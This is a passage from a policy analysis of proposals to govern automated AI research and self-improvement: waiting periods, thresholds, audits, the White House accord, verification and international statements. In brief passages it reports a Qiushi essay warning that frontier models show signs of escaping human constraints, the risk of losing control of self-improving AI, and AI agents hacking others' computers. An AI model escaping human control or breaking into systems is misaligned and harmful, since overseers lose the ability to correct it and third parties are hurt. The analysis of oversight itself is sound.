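Anthropic has a commercial interest here. It already observes a short wait, so a law that made its rivals wait too would remove a disadvantage. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the plan, according to Parekh. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was already preparing to list its shares when Amodei first called for pacing, and that Elon Musk's xAI, which backed the call, had raised $20 billion to build more capable AI. Scientific American reports that sceptics took an earlier Anthropic warning as business strategy.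 However, Amodei describes six weeks as a substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry comes to control the rules meant to control it. Le Pogam similarly argues that the largest companies can afford large legal teams and would shut newcomers out.

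The outline does not fit this accusation well. Its rules would not apply to a start-up far behind the frontier. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and says that complying with the new rules should not protect companies from lawsuits. An industry seeking protection would usually ask for the opposite on both points.

The critics have a better argument when they point to Anthropic's lobbying. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Bullock likes the essay but expects Anthropic to oppose strong legislation in practice. The company's response to a real bill based on the five principles would show whether he is right.

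### Limits that begin at a threshold

Fist and colleagues would restrict automated research only once it became dangerous. Officials would first identify which research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff away from that activity. The company could use them to serve customers, build new applications, or do research that would make further automation safer.

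People who disagree about the future could accept this arrangement for different reasons. Someone who believes AI will never triple the pace of research gives up nothing by agreeing to a limit at that pace, and someone who expects an explosion gets a limit before it happens. Under the limit, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. Fist and colleagues want to avoid a daily repeat of the jump in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model.

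Nobody has set the thresholds. Fist and colleagues leave open which activities the thresholds should cover, whether the government should try to steer the freed resources, and how much time officials would have to decide. A threshold based on pace would also be slow to trigger.

It is also unclear what would persuade a company to stop its most valuable research. Revenue from serving more customers is some incentive, but a company that expected to pull far ahead of its rivals might need a much larger one or a legal order.

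For now, they mostly propose monitoring and preparation. They want near-term policies to be worthwhile even if automated research proves harmless, and to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. Few restrictions would meet those criteria, so most of their 23 recommendations concern information, security and technology for checking compliance.

### Auditors instead of standards

Dean Ball is also uncomfortable with the present situation. In Hyperdimensional in February 2026, Ball pointed out that no American rule required companies to test AI systems engineered by other AI systems, or limited what companies could do with the results of recursive self-improvement. But Ball opposed such rules for the time being. Ball thought officials would probably design them badly and make safety worse, and that more advanced AI would soon change both what standards could achieve and what people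 wanted from them.

Ball recommends independent auditing. The California and New York laws make companies publish safety policies, but nobody regularly checks that the companies follow them. Ball compares this to requiring Walmart to publish its accounts without having them audited. In finance, private firms do the auditing, a private non-profit writes the accounting standards, and a federal regulator oversees the system. Ball estimates, with help from Codex, that audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of their revenue on average.

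Audits would be clearly better than trust alone, but they show only that a company does what its policy says, so a company with a weak policy would pass easily. If companies choose and pay their auditors, they may also look for lenient ones. An earlier Anthropic framework, described by The Decoder, includes a system meant to prevent this by rating evaluators and assigning them to companies.

Ball's doubts about officials are reasonable, given how many existing rules and bills have gaps. Those doubts count most strongly against detailed technical standards. A simple duty to wait, or to report how much research AI does, would not require officials to know the best way to train a model.

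### Leaving it to the companies

Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the people at the frontier, Common Dreams reports. Trump argues that executives will be careful because their companies are at stake. Executives do know far more about their models than Congress does, and they have good reason to prevent accidents that would ruin them.

Companies have less reason to prevent harm to others, such as Hugging Face, than to themselves, and a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Amodei, whose own company would be subject to the rules, writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

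The administration's alternative to legislation is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump released on 29 September 2026. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports that, under the accord, each company monitors its models during training and deployment, has an internal team check the controls, brings in an outside auditor, and makes a committee of independent directors responsible for the process.

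Monitoring during training is useful for self-improving AI because it begins long before a model goes on sale. But IANS lists the risks as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking, and does not mention the automation of AI research. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common testing method or auditor. The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign.

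All six companies benefit from promises that carry no penalty. Nvidia has a further interest because it sells the chips that AI research uses. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with Amodei's September call for pacing, but the heads of several AI companies supported it.

### Who could check, and what would programmers notice?

A good test of each proposal's scope is whether it would cover an engineer who asks a coding assistant to make a training program run 10% faster.

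| Proposal | What an inspector would have to establish | What changes for the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate limits on self-improvement | Whether AI or people are building the next model | Depends entirely on the definition |
| Ban on superintelligence | What an unfinished model will be able to do | Nothing, unless a general pause stops the project |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Whether researchers used a new model too early | An older assistant for two or three months |
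| Limits beyond a threshold | How much AI has sped up research | Nothing until the company crosses it |
| Independent audits | Whether the company follows its own policy | Nothing, unless the policy says so |
| White House accord | Whatever the company's auditor examines | Nothing |

Programmers at a bank or a hospital would notice little change under most of these proposals, because the rules apply to AI developers. But a long pause would delay their access to better AI assistants.

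The waiting period is the easiest to check because it covers one model and a fixed set of dates, and a company's logs record who used the model and when. The exemption for safety work is harder to check because research into catching a model's mistakes can also make the next model more capable. An evaluator would have to review the projects as well as the logs.

Monitoring self-improvement requires a lot of access. According to thezvi, companies that promised evaluators employee-level access have not fully provided it, partly to protect their intellectual property. thezvi also expects companies to be able to game written risk reports. For example, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate policy of its own.

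Inspectors would have even less access between countries that distrust each other. Fist and colleagues want CAISI and industry to build equipment for testing verification methods, along with a data centre whose activities outsiders could fully verify. They also want intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor computing in other countries without those countries' cooperation. Brakel wants governments to invest in similar technology so that a future agreement can include both China and the United States.

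Inspectors can count chips and may one day be able to tell roughly what they are being used for. It would be much harder to tell whether a person or an AI system chose an experiment. A treaty that limited the compute for AI research would therefore be easier to verify than one that limited the automation of that research, though it would also slow research that people do themselves.

### Would limits hand the lead to China?

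"Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said when the accord came out, adding that there would probably be no second place. If that is right, even a short delay could have serious consequences.

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. One 90-day waiting period would not use up that lead, but the delay of about nine months calculated above for six periods could use up most or all of it if Chinese companies continued at full speed. Amodei's plan therefore depends on slowing China in other ways. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some of these measures would also benefit Anthropic commercially.

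There are two good replies to the objection about China. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially when measured by whether China could push the frontier forward itself. Companies that learn from American models would have less to learn if those models improved more slowly. The other reply is that the first country to automate AI research gains nothing from being first if it loses control of the result.

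The same problem exists within the United States. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to delay its next model. A federal law could make all American companies wait together, but it could not bind Chinese ones.

Chinese officials have shown some concern about the same risks. On 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. Such rules could cover a model before its release, depending on their wording. The same month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

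These statements do not commit China to any limit on self-improvement, and a country can worry about a technology while racing to build it. American and Chinese officials have made some practical progress. They discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), and Amodei credits the White House with steps to establish a hotline for reporting incidents. Fist and colleagues propose using these talks to draft joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them.

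### What other governments have called for

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Leaders or ministers of 20 countries signed it at its launch: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission.

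The statement makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
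3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene countries when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The signatories do not promise to pass any law. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and specifies no thresholds. The statement warns that AI development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks, but it doesn't mention self-improvement. Its use of "deployment" could mean a public release or a company's own use, an ambiguity that also causes problems in the EU.

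Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency can look for uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and detectable. Automated research leaves no comparable trace, so an AI agency would probably have to start by monitoring chips and data centres.

The United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan were not among the first signatories of the declaration calling for global regulation. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) reports that Britain's prime minister prefers to develop safety standards through the G20 during the UK's presidency in 2027. This approach is much milder than the ban in the British bill. ChannelNews also reports that Amodei advised the UN Security Council to begin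 with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons, followed by common tests and incident reporting. None of these suggestions would directly limit self-improvement.

France's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), issued on 9 November, commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call lacks enforcement power.

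Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, doubts that governments should put their effort into a global agreement. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Spielkamp argues that negotiations would take years while companies carried on, and that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing European law and the laws against hacking. Prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would, in Spielkamp's view, soon end the reckless behaviour. Prosecutors could use hacking laws against a company whose agents broke into someone else's computers, but those laws would not help with a company that automated its research, kept its agents under control and moved too fast for anyone else to prepare.
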